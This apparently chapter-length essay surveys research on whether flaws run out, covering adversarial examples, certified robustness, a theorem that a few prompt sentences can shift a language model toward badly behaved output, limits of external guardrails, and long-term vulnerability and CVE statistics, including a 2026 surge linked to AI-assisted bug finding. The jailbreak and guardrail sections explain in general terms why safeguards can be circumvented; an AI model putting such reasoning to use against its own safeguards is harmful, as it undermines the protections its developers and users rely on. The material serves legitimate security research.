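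*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) cites human vision as evidence that adversarial examples are not inevitable, since people can usually tell cats from dogs despite small changes to the picture. According to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the inevitability theorems assume that each class is spread smoothly over its space. If the data are instead bunched into small regions, that assumption fails, and theory alone cannot settle whether adversarial examples must exist. If the classes are also well separated, a robust classifier exists. Ordinary training might still not find it, as shown by the network that moved away from a perfect solution during training.

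### Bugs or features?

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples, treated above as mistakes, exploit patterns that really do predict the right answer. They define a feature as anything a model can compute from an image, such as how furry it looks. Some useful features survive small changes to the image. Others are just as useful on ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse them with a change that people cannot see. Training for accuracy does not favor the first kind.

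In their main experiment, they took each CIFAR-10 training image, picked one of the ten classes at random, and altered the image very slightly so that an ordinary model assigned it to that class. They then relabelled the image to match. To a person, the resulting training set was nonsense, with dogs labelled as ships and frogs as cats. They trained a new model on this set alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

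The new model got 63.3 per cent right, against 95.3 per cent for a model with normal training and 10 per cent for guessing. A harder version of the experiment replaced the random choice with a fixed rule (every dog was labelled, say, a ship), so the visible content of the training images consistently pointed to the wrong class. A model trained on these images still got 43.7 per cent right. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried information about what real ships and cats look like, in a form that people don't perceive.

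In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mostly the features used by a model that resists small changes. Ordinary training on those images produced a fairly robust model. Part of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, which would also help explain why an adversarial example made for one model often works on another. Models trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile features, even if they differ in design and share no code.

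This makes "bug" a less fitting word. A programmer who forgets a length check has failed to do what she intended, whereas a model that relies on an invisible but accurate pattern has done what its training rewarded, and removing the pattern may lower its accuracy. The model can still have a vulnerability, because that depends on whether someone can violate a security policy. A shop camera that mistakes a thief for a member of staff is a security problem even if the features it relies on are predictive.

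Ilyas and colleagues did not claim to explain every adversarial example. They note that Preetum Nakkiran built some that do not use predictive features and from which a new model cannot learn anything useful. Critics also published replies in the journal *Distill*. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), the initial sceptics ended up replicating and extending the results. The dispute has since moved to what makes a feature useful. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that usefulness for one kind of training is too weak a test and proposes checking whether the features also help models trained in other ways.

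### Guarantees within a radius

Some models come with a proof that no small change to a given image can alter the answer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) gives an exact guarantee for a method that works with any image classifier. The method makes many copies of the image with random noise added, has the classifier label each copy, and returns the most common label. If an attacker shifts the image a little, the noisy copies shift by the same amount and mostly overlap with the old ones, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

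Suppose that the noise has standard deviation σ, that the winning label gets a share p_A of the votes and that the runner-up gets p_B. The answer then stays the same for every change shorter than:

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

With σ = 0.5 and a vote of 99 per cent to 1 per cent, R is about 1.16. The proof requires no assumptions about how the classifier works internally, so it applies even when nobody understands those workings. Users cannot compute a neural network's vote shares exactly, so they estimate them from samples and accept a small risk, which they choose, that the guarantee is wrong.

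More noise gives a larger radius but makes the image harder to recognise. Cohen and colleagues measured the trade-off on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

| Length of change | Correct, with a guarantee against every change up to that length | Correct when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These figures also test the assumptions behind the claim that failures are inevitable. If each class of photographs were spread evenly over all possible images, the theorem of Shafahi and colleagues would leave at most about 0.03 per cent of them safe from changes of length 1. Cohen and colleagues certified 37 per cent, so real photographs must be much more concentrated than an even spread. However, most photographs had no guarantee even at the smallest radius in the table.

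Like the seL4 proof, the guarantee covers only what it specifies. A certified classifier's answer will stay the same under small changes to pixel values, but that answer may have been wrong to begin with, and the radius does not cover a 20-degree rotation of the picture. For text, even specifying the radius is hard. Adding the word "not" to an instruction changes the text very little but should alter the response, and an attacker can request the same forbidden thing in two prompts with no words in common.

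### Behaviour that training leaves behind

For language models, the best-known impossibility argument uses probability instead of distance. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, described a model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well-behaved (P₊) and one badly behaved (P₋):

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊.

The weight α is the share of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. Safety training makes α small. But a prompt is evidence about which source the text comes from, and so it changes the weights. Wolf and colleagues assume that the two sources stay distinguishable, in the sense that each further sentence of a suitable prompt multiplies the odds in favour of the bad source by at least e^β on average. After k such sentences the odds are roughly:

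(α / (1 − α)) × e^(βk).

With α = one in a billion and β = 5, four sentences raise the weight of the bad source to about 33 per cent and five raise it to almost 99 per cent. If better training makes α a thousand times smaller, six sentences still raise the weight to about 91 per cent. Similarly, under the formal theorem, a prompt can bring the model's behaviour as close as desired to that of the bad source, and the length needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. A thousandfold smaller α means roughly a thousandth as many failures for ordinary users, but an attacker needs just one or two more sentences.

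Wolf and colleagues extended the result to some common protections. If the developer puts a standing instruction before every conversation, the length of the prompt an attacker needs grows in proportion to the length of the instruction. If the system generates many answers and shows only the best-behaved one, the attacker needs extra length that grows with the logarithm of the number of answers. They also found hints that training on human ratings makes α smaller but β larger, since β was about five times higher in a chat model trained this way than in the raw model it came from. If that holds generally, the training would make bad behaviour rarer but easier to bring out on purpose, though they left this as a conjecture.

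Wolf and colleagues' theorem requires the mixture to contain a whole source of bad behaviour that remains bad after every prompt and remains easy to tell from the good source however long the prompt becomes. Their summary, that the result covers any behaviour with some chance of occurring, is too broad. A language model typically gives some tiny probability to every possible text, including the correct design of a machine that nobody has invented, but no prompt will reliably make it produce that design. Whether real models contain the kind of source the theorem requires is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one, so they used a second model that they had trained to misbehave as a stand-in. In experiments with Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, the behaviour shifted within a few sentences, about as fast as the theory predicts. The behaviours were mild, such as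 disagreeableness, and the theorem concerns only the next sentence that the model produces, so we can infer little from it about a long task that needs knowledge the model may not have.

If safety training removed the bad source completely, α would be zero and the theorem would not apply. But nobody can confirm by sampling that α is zero. Wolf and colleagues estimated α at between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion for the behaviours they studied. To be 95 per cent confident that α was no larger than the lower figure, testers would need about thirty trillion samples without a failure.

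### Guards outside the model

A developer can leave the model unchanged and filter its inputs or outputs. Wolf and colleagues' theorem does not cover filters that block text outright, but other results do. According to *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, there are serious computational barriers to filtering harmful prompts and outputs from outside the model. The paper concludes that developers cannot leave judgments about harm to a separate filter. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on guardrails by extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

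*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) is more precise about what such results rule out. It shows that for some policies no perfect guardrail exists, even with a second language model as the guard. But the result sets no positive lower bound on the average error, so a guardrail that must sometimes fail may still fail rarely enough to be useful. None of these theorems gives a value for p.

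It also matters which mistakes the operator can tolerate. No guard can tell, for every program a coding assistant might write, whether it would publish the user's passwords. A guard that blocks all programs would never let a bad one through, but it would make the assistant useless. The operator could also run the assistant's programs on an isolated machine that holds no passwords, so that no guard has to make this judgment.

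## Studies that follow one software product for years

The number of flaws reported across all software cannot show whether finding and fixing them leaves fewer to find, because flaws in new code can replace those removed from old code. Researchers therefore pick one release of one product and count only the reported flaws that were in it from the start. If repairs reduce the number that remain, reports of those flaws should become rarer.

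### How to date a flaw

Studying one product's flaws over many years requires knowing when each flaw entered the code, which public databases seldom record. Researchers reconstruct the date from the version history, the log that developers keep of every change. They find the repair, note which lines it changed, and trace those lines back to the first release that contained them. If a repair in 2005 changes lines that a programmer wrote in 1997, researchers attribute the flaw to the 1997 code.

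Tracing when a flaw was introduced can leave a wide range of possible dates. Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, automated the tracing for the Firefox browser and for OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prioritise security. In one OpenBSD case, the repair deleted a function of 64 lines. Developers had last changed one line before release 4.5 and the other 63 before release 6.2, more than eight years later, so the flaw could be old or new. Shi and colleagues used both the earliest and the latest possible date for each flaw, and these were the same for 38 per cent of the OpenBSD flaws and 44 per cent of the Firefox ones.

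### Four operating systems

Eric Rescorla began this line of research by asking whether finding flaws does any good. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, compared two choices for a researcher who has just found one. If she publishes it, attackers learn of it and do some damage, C_pub, before everyone has installed the repair. If she keeps quiet, there is a chance p that an attacker finds the flaw too. He then uses it in secret, at a further cost C_priv, and the public damage follows anyway once the secret is out. Publishing lowers the expected cost only if:

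p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, publishing a flaw does more good than harm only when p, the probability that someone else would find it, exceeds one half. Rescorla argued that p can be no higher than the share of a product's flaws that anyone ever finds. If that share is small, so is p, and publishing may do more harm than good.

He therefore examined reports about single releases of four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and a version of Red Hat Linux. For three of them, he could not rule out that people were finding flaws at a constant rate. Reports about Red Hat fell over time, but he noted that other factors might explain the decline.

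A large but finite stock of security bugs also yields a nearly constant rate of discovery for years. The data therefore do not support the stronger reading in Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, which took the result to suggest that the supply is practically inexhaustible. The blog's rule of thumb of about one serious security bug per 3,000 lines of industrial code gives about 10,000 bugs in a product of 30 million lines. Repairing 40 a year would remove only 1.6 per cent of them in four years.

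### OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter doubted Rescorla's data in their 2006 paper *Milk or Wine*. He had used ICAT, the forerunner of the National Vulnerability Database. ICAT did not reliably record whether old versions of a program contained a flaw, so an old flaw could look new. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because it was a hard test of the claim that fixing flaws does not deplete them. If reports stayed constant even for a system whose developers hunted flaws so persistently, the same would presumably hold for less careful projects.

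They merged the project's own security page with four public databases, and read earlier versions of the source code by hand to date each flaw. Their data cover fifteen releases over 7.5 years, from May 1998 to November 2005, and contain 140 vulnerabilities. Of these, 87 were already in the first release they studied, version 2.3. In successive periods of about six months, developers repaired this many of the 87:

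5, 11, 6, 5, 12, 12, 4, 3, 8, 6, 2, 2, 7, 3, 1.

The first three years showed no decline, with 22 repairs in the first eighteen months and 29 in the next eighteen. But reports fell over the whole study. When Ozment and Schechter split it in half by date of report, they counted 58 in the first half and 28 in the second, and the 95 per cent confidence intervals (43 to 73 and 18 to 38) do not overlap. A formal test for a trend became significant only by the end of the sixth year.

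The decline was slow. Half of the reported flaws in the original release took more than 2.6 years to find. The median for all its flaws would be at least that long, because the calculation leaves out those that nobody had found by 2005. Ozment and Schechter tried to fit seven standard curves to the reports. Only one passed their tests, a logarithmic curve on which the discovery rate falls from about 19 flaws a year at the start to about 9 at the end. From this curve they estimated that people had found 68 per cent of the original flaws. But the total on such a curve keeps rising for as long as people search, though more and more slowly, as it does in the 1/t model of flaws that differ in difficulty. If the same curve had continued, people would still have been finding about four flaws a year in the 1998 code in 2020.

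Two features of the data may exaggerate the fall. Outside suppliers provided some of OpenBSD's components and often fixed several secret flaws in one update, which Ozment and Schechter had to count as one flaw. They also had no record of how many people were looking for flaws, for how long or with what skill, so waning interest could produce the same pattern as a shrinking number of remaining flaws. An earlier paper, Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (2005), used a smaller data set and predicted that depletion would begin earlier and go faster than the fuller data later showed.

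Shi and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020. They collected 263 flaws, of which 114 were discovered after Ozment and Schechter's study. That is about 8 a year in old and new code together, compared with about 19 a year for the 140 flaws in the earlier study. The two teams counted somewhat differently, but a fall this large over two decades is hard to attribute to counting rules alone. It could still be because people searched less.

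Shi and colleagues concluded that both OpenBSD and Firefox become more secure with time, because the number of flaws per million lines falls from release to release. Part of this fall comes from how they counted. They included only flaws found by 2020, so people had twenty years to find the flaws in a release from 2000 but only one year for a release from 2019. Suppose a product always contains 10,000 flaws, with 200 found and 200 added each year, and a study of it ends in year 20. By then people will have found about 3,300 of the flaws that were present at the start, 1,800 of those present in year 10 and 200 of those present in year 19. The count falls by 94 per cent even though the product always contains the same number of flaws. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the latest releases they studied probably contain more flaws than they counted, but the problem affects the earlier releases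 too.

Research on OpenBSD found no clear improvement in newly written code, as the number of flaws per line of new code rose and fell between releases without a trend. Ozment and Schechter had earlier found similar variation in the early releases, where new code contained between 0 and 33 reported flaws per million lines. The highest rate was in version 2.4, which introduced encryption software that people looking for flaws were especially likely to examine.

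### PHP, OpenJDK and Debian

Alexopoulos, Habib and colleagues (2018) reached the opposite conclusion for different products in *M-STAR*. They studied Debian, a free operating system that distributes tens of thousands of software packages, and tested whether an established version of a program becomes safe while new flaws come from new code.

PHP is a language that runs on the servers of most websites. Before version 7 entered Debian's testing area, people were reporting about 4 flaws a quarter in version 5, and the rate was stable. Afterwards the rate rose to about 10 a quarter. Alexopoulos and colleagues checked all 93 flaws that affected version 7 between January 2016 and November 2017, and found that 78 of them were also in version 5. The new release had apparently attracted people who hoped to find mistakes in the new code but mostly found ones that were already in the old version.

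OpenJDK, a free implementation of the Java platform, showed no such jump, but no real decline either. Version 7 averaged 11.3 reported flaws a quarter before its successor appeared and 10.6 after. Of 38 flaws reported in version 8 in the second half of 2017, 36 also affected version 7, and 31 affected version 6, which Debian had first included in 2008. Reported flaws in Debian 7 as a whole rose slightly from 2013 to 2017, though the counts for about a year of that period may include some flaws that were only in the next release.

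Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the search for flaws to cutting the tip off an iceberg, which then rises a little. Their PHP result partly supports this comparison. The quiet period before version 7 did not mean that version 5 had few flaws left, because the same code yielded more than twice as many once people looked harder. But, as with Firefox's jump in 2026, the rate of discovery can rise with search effort even while the number of remaining flaws falls, so the PHP figures cannot show that repairs had no effect.

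Measurements of how long flaws survive support the same conclusion as the Debian histories. In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022), Alexopoulos and other colleagues estimated average lifetimes for flaws in large free software projects. Their method tolerates errors in dating individual flaws as long as the errors roughly cancel out over a large sample. The average lifetime was about four years overall, about two for Chromium (the browser on which Google Chrome is based) and about seven for OpenSSL (a widely used encryption library). The average age of flaws when developers repaired them also rose over the years, as did the age of the code. GitHub's *Securing the world's software* (2021), which covers many thousands of projects on that code-hosting site, also reported that flaws often go undetected for more than four years.

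Shi and colleagues reported shorter lifetimes for flaws, with a median of 477 days in OpenBSD and 308 days in Firefox. These figures tend to understate lifetimes because they use the latest possible date of introduction for each flaw. Even so, a tenth of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than seven years.

Old flaws survive partly because developers leave some old code unchanged. Lohn (2018), in *Timelines for In-Code Discovery of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities and Supply-Chain Attacks*, compared 47 versions of Firefox line by line. By 2016, developers had altered only about half of the distinct lines of C++ in the 2011 version. The curve he fitted to the changes levelled off at 78 per cent, which suggests that about a fifth of the lines would never be altered. For JavaScript, the corresponding share was about two thirds.

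### Fitting curves to the record

If vulnerability discovery followed a known curve, an analyst could fit it to data from a product's first few years and estimate how many flaws remain. Nguyen and Massacci (2012), in *An Independent Validation of Vulnerability Discovery Models*, tested six such curves, all proposed by other researchers, on 17 releases of Firefox, Chrome and Internet Explorer. A statistical test rejected 55 of the 102 fits, and many of the other 47 were inconclusive.

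Two of the curves differ on whether flaws run out. Rescorla's exponential curve assumes a finite stock of equally findable flaws, while the logarithmic curve, which had fitted OpenBSD, has no upper limit. Each curve fitted nine releases well enough not to be rejected, and the nine were the same for both. The data from these browsers therefore could not show whether the supply of flaws is finite.

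The most successful curve, which the test rejected for only three releases, was S-shaped. Its inventors assumed that people find few flaws while they are learning a new product, then many, and then few again as the product goes out of date and they lose interest in it. So even if a product's total levels off and the S-shaped curve fits well, this does not show that few flaws remain.

None of the six curves fit the data for Firefox 1.0. People reported flaws in it steadily for about 20 months and hardly any for the next 20. Reports then increased again, although Mozilla had stopped supporting that version. Nguyen and Massacci attribute this increase to later versions having inherited much of its code. When researchers found a flaw in a current version, it was often in version 1.0 too.

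The results of curve fitting also depended on how a flaw was defined. Nguyen and Massacci use an illustration based on Firefox to show that one set of problems can count as six flaws in Mozilla's advisories, ten in the National Vulnerability Database and fourteen in Mozilla's bug tracker. They repeated their tests with five definitions, and the curves performed best on database entries confirmed by the vendor's advisories. Shi and colleagues had the same difficulty, because 136 of their 263 OpenBSD flaws had no CVE number, while in Firefox a single CVE number often covered several flaws. A comparison with AI systems would need a common unit, and the flaw is not a reliable one even between two conventional programs.

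More flexible methods have not forecast much better. Alexopoulos and colleagues trained a neural network on the flaw history of each Debian package up to 2016 and used it to predict how many flaws would be reported in the first nine months of 2017. The prediction was close for Chromium, with 80 flaws predicted and 74 reported, but too low for the Linux kernel (35 predicted, 70 reported) and OpenJDK (14 predicted, 42 reported).

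### Why the histories disagree

| Study | Code | Reports of flaws in the existing code |
|---|---|---|
| Rescorla | One release each of four operating systems | No demonstrable decline in three |
| Ozment and Schechter | OpenBSD 2.3, 1998–2005 | From 58 in the first half to 28 in the second |
| Alexopoulos and colleagues | PHP 5, before and after its successor | From about 4 a quarter to about 10 |
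| Alexopoulos and colleagues | OpenJDK 7, before and after its successor | From 11.3 a quarter to 10.6 |
| Nguyen and Massacci | Firefox 1.0 | Steady, then few, then rising after support ended |

The choice of product explains some of the disagreement. OpenBSD's developers had audited the whole system before the study began, repairing many flaws without reporting them, and they kept looking for more. A decline there shows that sustained work can reduce the number of flaws found in old code, but not that other projects achieve this. Researchers' choice of which products to follow also introduces bias. In Debian, 540 packages had exactly one recorded vulnerability between 2001 and 2016, which is too few to show a trend. The products with long histories are large and popular, and many of them face the internet, so the claim that software keeps yielding flaws rests mainly on such products.

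Search effort is harder to account for because nobody recorded it. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, came closer than most to measuring it by counting the people who made security repairs. They reasoned that if flaws were becoming scarce, repairs should become less frequent. In products from the browser maker Mozilla (292 reports) and in the web server Tomcat (21 reports), the number of people making repairs rose and fell in proportion to the number of repairs. If those people stand in for effort, each was repairing about as many flaws as before, which would be evidence against flaws becoming scarce. But the people who repair flaws are often not the ones who find them, and a project may assign more staff when more reports arrive.

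New code can also affect flaw counts, even in studies that try to exclude it. PHP 5 received updates throughout its life, and these may have introduced some of its later flaws. However, 74 of the 78 flaws it shared with PHP 7 were already in the older 5.4 branch. In OpenBSD, the original code made up 61 per cent of the lines at the end of the study and accounted for 62 per cent of the flaws, so over that period it had about as many flaws per line as the code added later.

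The prediction drawn from software for an AI model with fixed parameters depends on whether software products yield new flaws only because developers add code. Old code in PHP, OpenJDK and OpenBSD continued to yield flaws for years, so added code is only part of the explanation. The OpenBSD record also suggests that the yield from unchanged code can halve within a decade, and the prediction for AI would have to include a similar decline.

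### When two people find the same flaw

Researchers have also measured the overlap between independent searchers, from which Geer proposed to estimate the stock.

The RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, 2017) examines more than 200 secret flaws for which a private group had built working attacks. It estimates that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock* (Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, 2017) examines more than 4,300 flaws in Chrome, Firefox, OpenSSL and Android. It estimates that at least two people independently find 15 to 20 per cent of flaws within a year. For Android alone, the share reached 20 per cent within 90 days.

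Ablon and Bogart studied flaws that skilled attackers had found worth keeping, and they counted a match only when someone found the flaw and made it public. Herr, Schneier and Morris instead used records of flaws that people had reported for repair. Many bug hunters run similar tools on the same popular programs and seek the same rewards, so duplicates are to be expected.

If every flaw were equally easy to find, these percentages would be the rates at which searchers deplete a fixed stock. At 5.7 per cent a year, they would halve it in about 12 years. At 15 to 20 per cent, they would need three to four. Real stocks should shrink more slowly, because both data sets contain only flaws that someone has already found, and these are easier to find than most of those that remain.

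The figures can also be used in Rescorla's inequality. If the choice is between publishing a flaw now and staying silent for a year, a 5.7 per cent chance of rediscovery means that secret attacks would have to do more than 16 times as much damage as public ones for publishing to be the better choice. With a 20 per cent chance, they would have to do more than four times as much. Rescorla deliberately favoured publishing by assuming that everyone who rediscovers a flaw is an attacker. However, a flaw kept secret is still there after the year is over, and the chance that someone else finds it keeps growing.

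### Removing a whole class of flaw

All these studies concern flaws that people find and repair one at a time. Developers can also change how they write software so that a certain kind of mistake becomes nearly impossible. The best-documented case is Android, which Google wrote largely in C and C++. Programs in these languages are prone to memory errors such as buffer overflows, which accounted for most of Android's vulnerabilities. Around 2019, Google began shifting new code to languages that prevent such errors, including Rust, which checks most uses of memory before the program runs.

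Jeff Vander Stoep and Alex Rebert of Google reported in *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) that memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, which a rise in other flaws would not explain. Vander Stoep reported in *Rust in Android* (2025) that the share had dropped below 20 per cent.

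Google reduced Android's memory flaws without rewriting most of the old code. Vander Stoep and Rebert explain the result by the lifetimes of flaws. If the average flaw survives about four years and lifetimes follow an exponential curve, as Alexopoulos and colleagues measured in 2022, then code that developers leave alone for five years keeps less than a third of its original flaws. Most memory flaws should then be in recent code, so it should be enough to stop adding new ones. The fall in Android's numbers matches this explanation and is some of the better evidence that old code loses its flaws over time. But the explanation depends on lifetimes that researchers measured only for flaws somebody found, which would leave out flaws that are extremely hard to find. OpenBSD's original code also doesn't fit the pattern, because for seven years it had as many flaws per line as newer code.

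Vander Stoep counted one memory-safety flaw in about five million lines of Android's new Rust code, an overflow in an image decoder that the team caught before release. His historical figure for Android's C and C++ code was about 1,000 per million lines. That C and C++ figure is more than a hundred times the density of reported flaws of all kinds in OpenBSD's original code, which is also mostly C. Part of the gap between Android and OpenBSD may be real, but Google searches Android far more intensively than volunteers could search OpenBSD in 2005, and it counts flaws by its own rules. The comparison between Rust and C or C++ within Android is more trustworthy because Google did the searching and counting for both.

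Rust does not prevent mistakes in a program's logic. An app written in it can still check the wrong permission or show one user another's files, and developers have to find and fix those errors one by one.

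## Yearly totals in public vulnerability databases

The yearly totals that appear in headlines, unlike the studies of single products, count flaws in old and new code across thousands of products. They also depend on which organisations may issue CVE numbers and which flaws those organisations choose to number.

### The series since 1999

The CVE list began in 1999 with 321 entries, according to *CVE Program Celebrates 25 Years of Impact in Cybersecurity* by MITRE, the non-profit organisation that runs the list. No single source covers all the years since then using one counting method. The security company Rapid7 (2018) gives 894 records for 1999. The CVE Program (2021) gives official totals for 2019 and 2020. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a data set from the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, has monthly counts from 2020 to 21 November 2026. The figures below for 2005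 to 2017 come from the NVD's data files, which group records by the year in the CVE number.

| Period | CVE records | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 894 | Rapid7 |
| 2005 | 4,764 | NVD files |
| 2010 | 5,190 | NVD files |
| 2016 | 10,471 | NVD files |
| 2017 | 16,528 | NVD files |
| 2019 | 17,309 | CVE Program |
| 2020 | 18,395 | CVE Program |
| 2021 | 19,862 | Epoch AI |
| 2022 | 24,647 | Epoch AI |
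| 2023 | 28,312 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 39,718 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 47,801 | Epoch AI |
| 2026, to 21 November | 100,928 | Epoch AI |
| October 2026 alone | 17,004 | Epoch AI |

The change from 2020 to 2021 depends on which count is used for 2020. The official total for 2020 is 18,395, but Epoch AI's monthly counts add up to 14,287. The software project limberduck lists 31,399 entries for that year, probably because it includes numbers that authorities reserved and never used. The 2021 total is 8 per cent above the official 2020 figure and 39 per cent above Epoch AI's.

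Two databases can show opposite changes for the same year. *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean?* (Jericho, 2026) uses VulnDB, a commercial database that has its own rules for what counts as one flaw and includes flaws without CVE numbers. It reports that vulnerabilities rose by more than 6,000 in 2021 and then fell by 591 in 2022. In Epoch AI's data, CVE records rose by 4,785 in 2022.

### What the jumps consist of

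The NVD count rose by 58 per cent in 2017. Until then, MITRE and the CERT Division, a long-established response centre, had issued nearly all the CVE numbers for flaws in other organisations' products, and Rapid7 says they had clearly fallen behind the pace of discovery. The CVE Program then spread the work among many more numbering authorities. The new authorities explain only part of the rise. Rapid7's *CVE 100K by the numbers* (2018) attributes a good share of it to established authorities issuing more numbers than before. The number of authorities has continued to grow, from 321 in the third quarter of 2023 to 409 a year later, according to the CVE Program.

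Two of the newer authorities, Patchstack and Wordfence, specialise in WordPress, a website-building system that thousands of outside developers extend with small programs called plugins. Both became numbering authorities in June 2021. In 2024, they published 8,091 records between them, a fifth of the 40,009 that the security researcher Jerry Gamblin counted for that year. Many plugin flaws are of long-familiar types. Developers have known for decades how to prevent cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to run his code in other visitors' browsers, but more than 8,000 records concerned it in 2025, according to the technology news site The Stack.

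The next jump came partly from the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. The kernel's developers became a numbering authority in February 2024 and published 4,325 records that year, equal to 39 per cent of the 11,191 rise in Gamblin's total between 2023 and 2024. The net effect was presumably smaller, since other authorities would have numbered some of those flaws anyway.

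The kernel team assigns vulnerability numbers to bugs very freely. Jericho quotes the team's reason, that "any bug could be a security bug", and adds that the team knows some of its records do not describe real vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a kernel developer who posts as gregkh, sorted the team's first 10,000 numbers (of which it rejected 254) by the year developers fixed the bug. For 4,375 of them, that year was 2023 or earlier, before the team could issue numbers. The yearly totals for 2024 and 2025 therefore include thousands of bugs that developers had fixed before 2024.

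This kind of backfilling dates from the list's early days. In 2000, MITRE asked for information about older flaws so that it could add them. Packt's *Industry Vulnerability Disclosure Trends* mentions a record with a 1999 number but a publication date in January 1989.

Duplicates inflate the totals too. Jericho describes researchers who "farm" CVE numbers, for example by finding a hobby program that its author has copied, renamed and barely changed, then requesting a new number for the same flaw in each copy. The counting rules call for one number when products share the faulty code, but Jericho says nobody in the CVE system checks. Duplicates are harder to spot in home routers. One researcher may describe a flaw by the function that contains it and another by the web address that triggers it, so even experienced analysts may not realize that both reports describe the same flaw.

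Jericho estimates that at least 4,000 of the 48,175 CVE records from 2025 are not distinct vulnerabilities, because VulnDB tracked only 44,146 vulnerabilities. But he also points out that records published in 2025 may concern flaws disclosed earlier. Those records would widen the gap without being duplicates, so the true number could be below 4,000.

Analysts also have to decide whether to count rejected records. Gamblin removed 2,112 of them from one year's data because some authorities publish their unused identifiers and immediately reject them. One day's batch contained 662 rejected records.

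### The rise of 2026

Each of these jumps came mainly from changes in who issued numbers and what they issued them for. The rise in 2026 was much larger and followed a year in which the level had hardly changed.

| Month | Records in 2025 | Records in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4,249 | 4,275 | +1% |
| April | 4,028 | 5,650 | +40% |
| July | 3,725 | 9,757 | +162% |
| October | 4,235 | 17,004 | +302% |

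The yearly total grew by about 25 per cent a year between 2021 and 2025. At that rate, October 2026 would have had about 5,300 records, but it had more than three times as many.

Programmers could in principle have caused this by writing worse code, or far more of it, but the age of flaws makes that very unlikely. If flaws last about four years on average, as in large free software projects, and lifetimes follow an exponential curve, only about 22 per cent of the flaws that people find in a given month are less than a year old, and 78 per cent are older. For the past year's code alone to quadruple the total, developers everywhere would have had to introduce flaws at almost 15 times their earlier rate for the whole year:

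0.78 + 0.22 × 14.6 ≈ 4.

Vulnerability totals rose fourfold in 2026, when the number of flaws in software changed little but people searched for them much harder. The year is therefore close to a natural experiment on the effect of searching, though not a clean one, because reporting habits changed at the same time.

### Backfilling in the spring

Reporting explains nearly all of the growth up to April. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, compared the first four months with the same months of 2025, authority by authority. GitHub went from 785 records to 4,313. It had long published security advisories under its own numbering, and it was now adding CVE numbers to old ones. VulnCheck, a security company that numbers flaws no other authority has claimed, went from 26 to 837. Together they added 4,339 records, while Epoch AI's total for all authorities rose by 4,324. The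 gains and losses everywhere else cancelled out. (Patchstack, for instance, published 1,391 fewer than the year before.)

Gamblin concluded that the list was covering more of the existing flaws and that software had not become less secure. His next forecast, which allowed for the higher rate of publication, predicted 5,784 records for October, about a third of the number that appeared. Unless the backfilling grew enormously after April, something else drove the rise in the summer and autumn.

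### AI-found vulnerabilities and greater interest

Figures from large vendors suggest that AI-assisted discovery is helping to raise vulnerability counts. Business Standard (2026) reports that Oracle fixed 1,449 vulnerabilities in its July update, up from 309 a year earlier, and that Microsoft disclosed 642 in July, nearly five times as many as in July 2025. An update to Google's Chrome browser fixed 433, compared with 11 in an equivalent update a year earlier. Google's staff found 401 of the 433, and Chrome's director of engineering attributed the increase to better AI models and the company's investment in using them.

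A separate analysis by Epoch AI (2026) covers only records of high- or critical-severity flaws published by 21 organisations, mostly large vendors and major open-source projects. Before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, these organisations had never published more than about 490 such records in a month. They published about 1,550 in June and about 2,500 in July. The analysis excludes VulnCheck and the WordPress companies and includes GitHub only for flaws in its own products, so the backfilling that dominated the spring cannot explain the increase.

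The extra records do not seem trivial either. In Epoch AI's full data, the share of records with a high or critical score rose from 41 per cent in October 2025 to 50 per cent in October 2026. But the authorities mostly assign these scores themselves, and participants in a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) warned that AI-assisted reports often exaggerate severity.

Vulnerabilities explicitly credited to AI account for much less of the rise. In *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) combined two lists of AI-found vulnerabilities and got 1,061. The number of CVE records grew by about 10,700 between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, so even if all 1,061 were new, they would make up a tenth of the increase. The count of 1,061 is a minimum, because nobody has to name the tool that found a flaw. A company that uses an AI model on its own code can publish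 the flaws it finds as ordinary internal discoveries.

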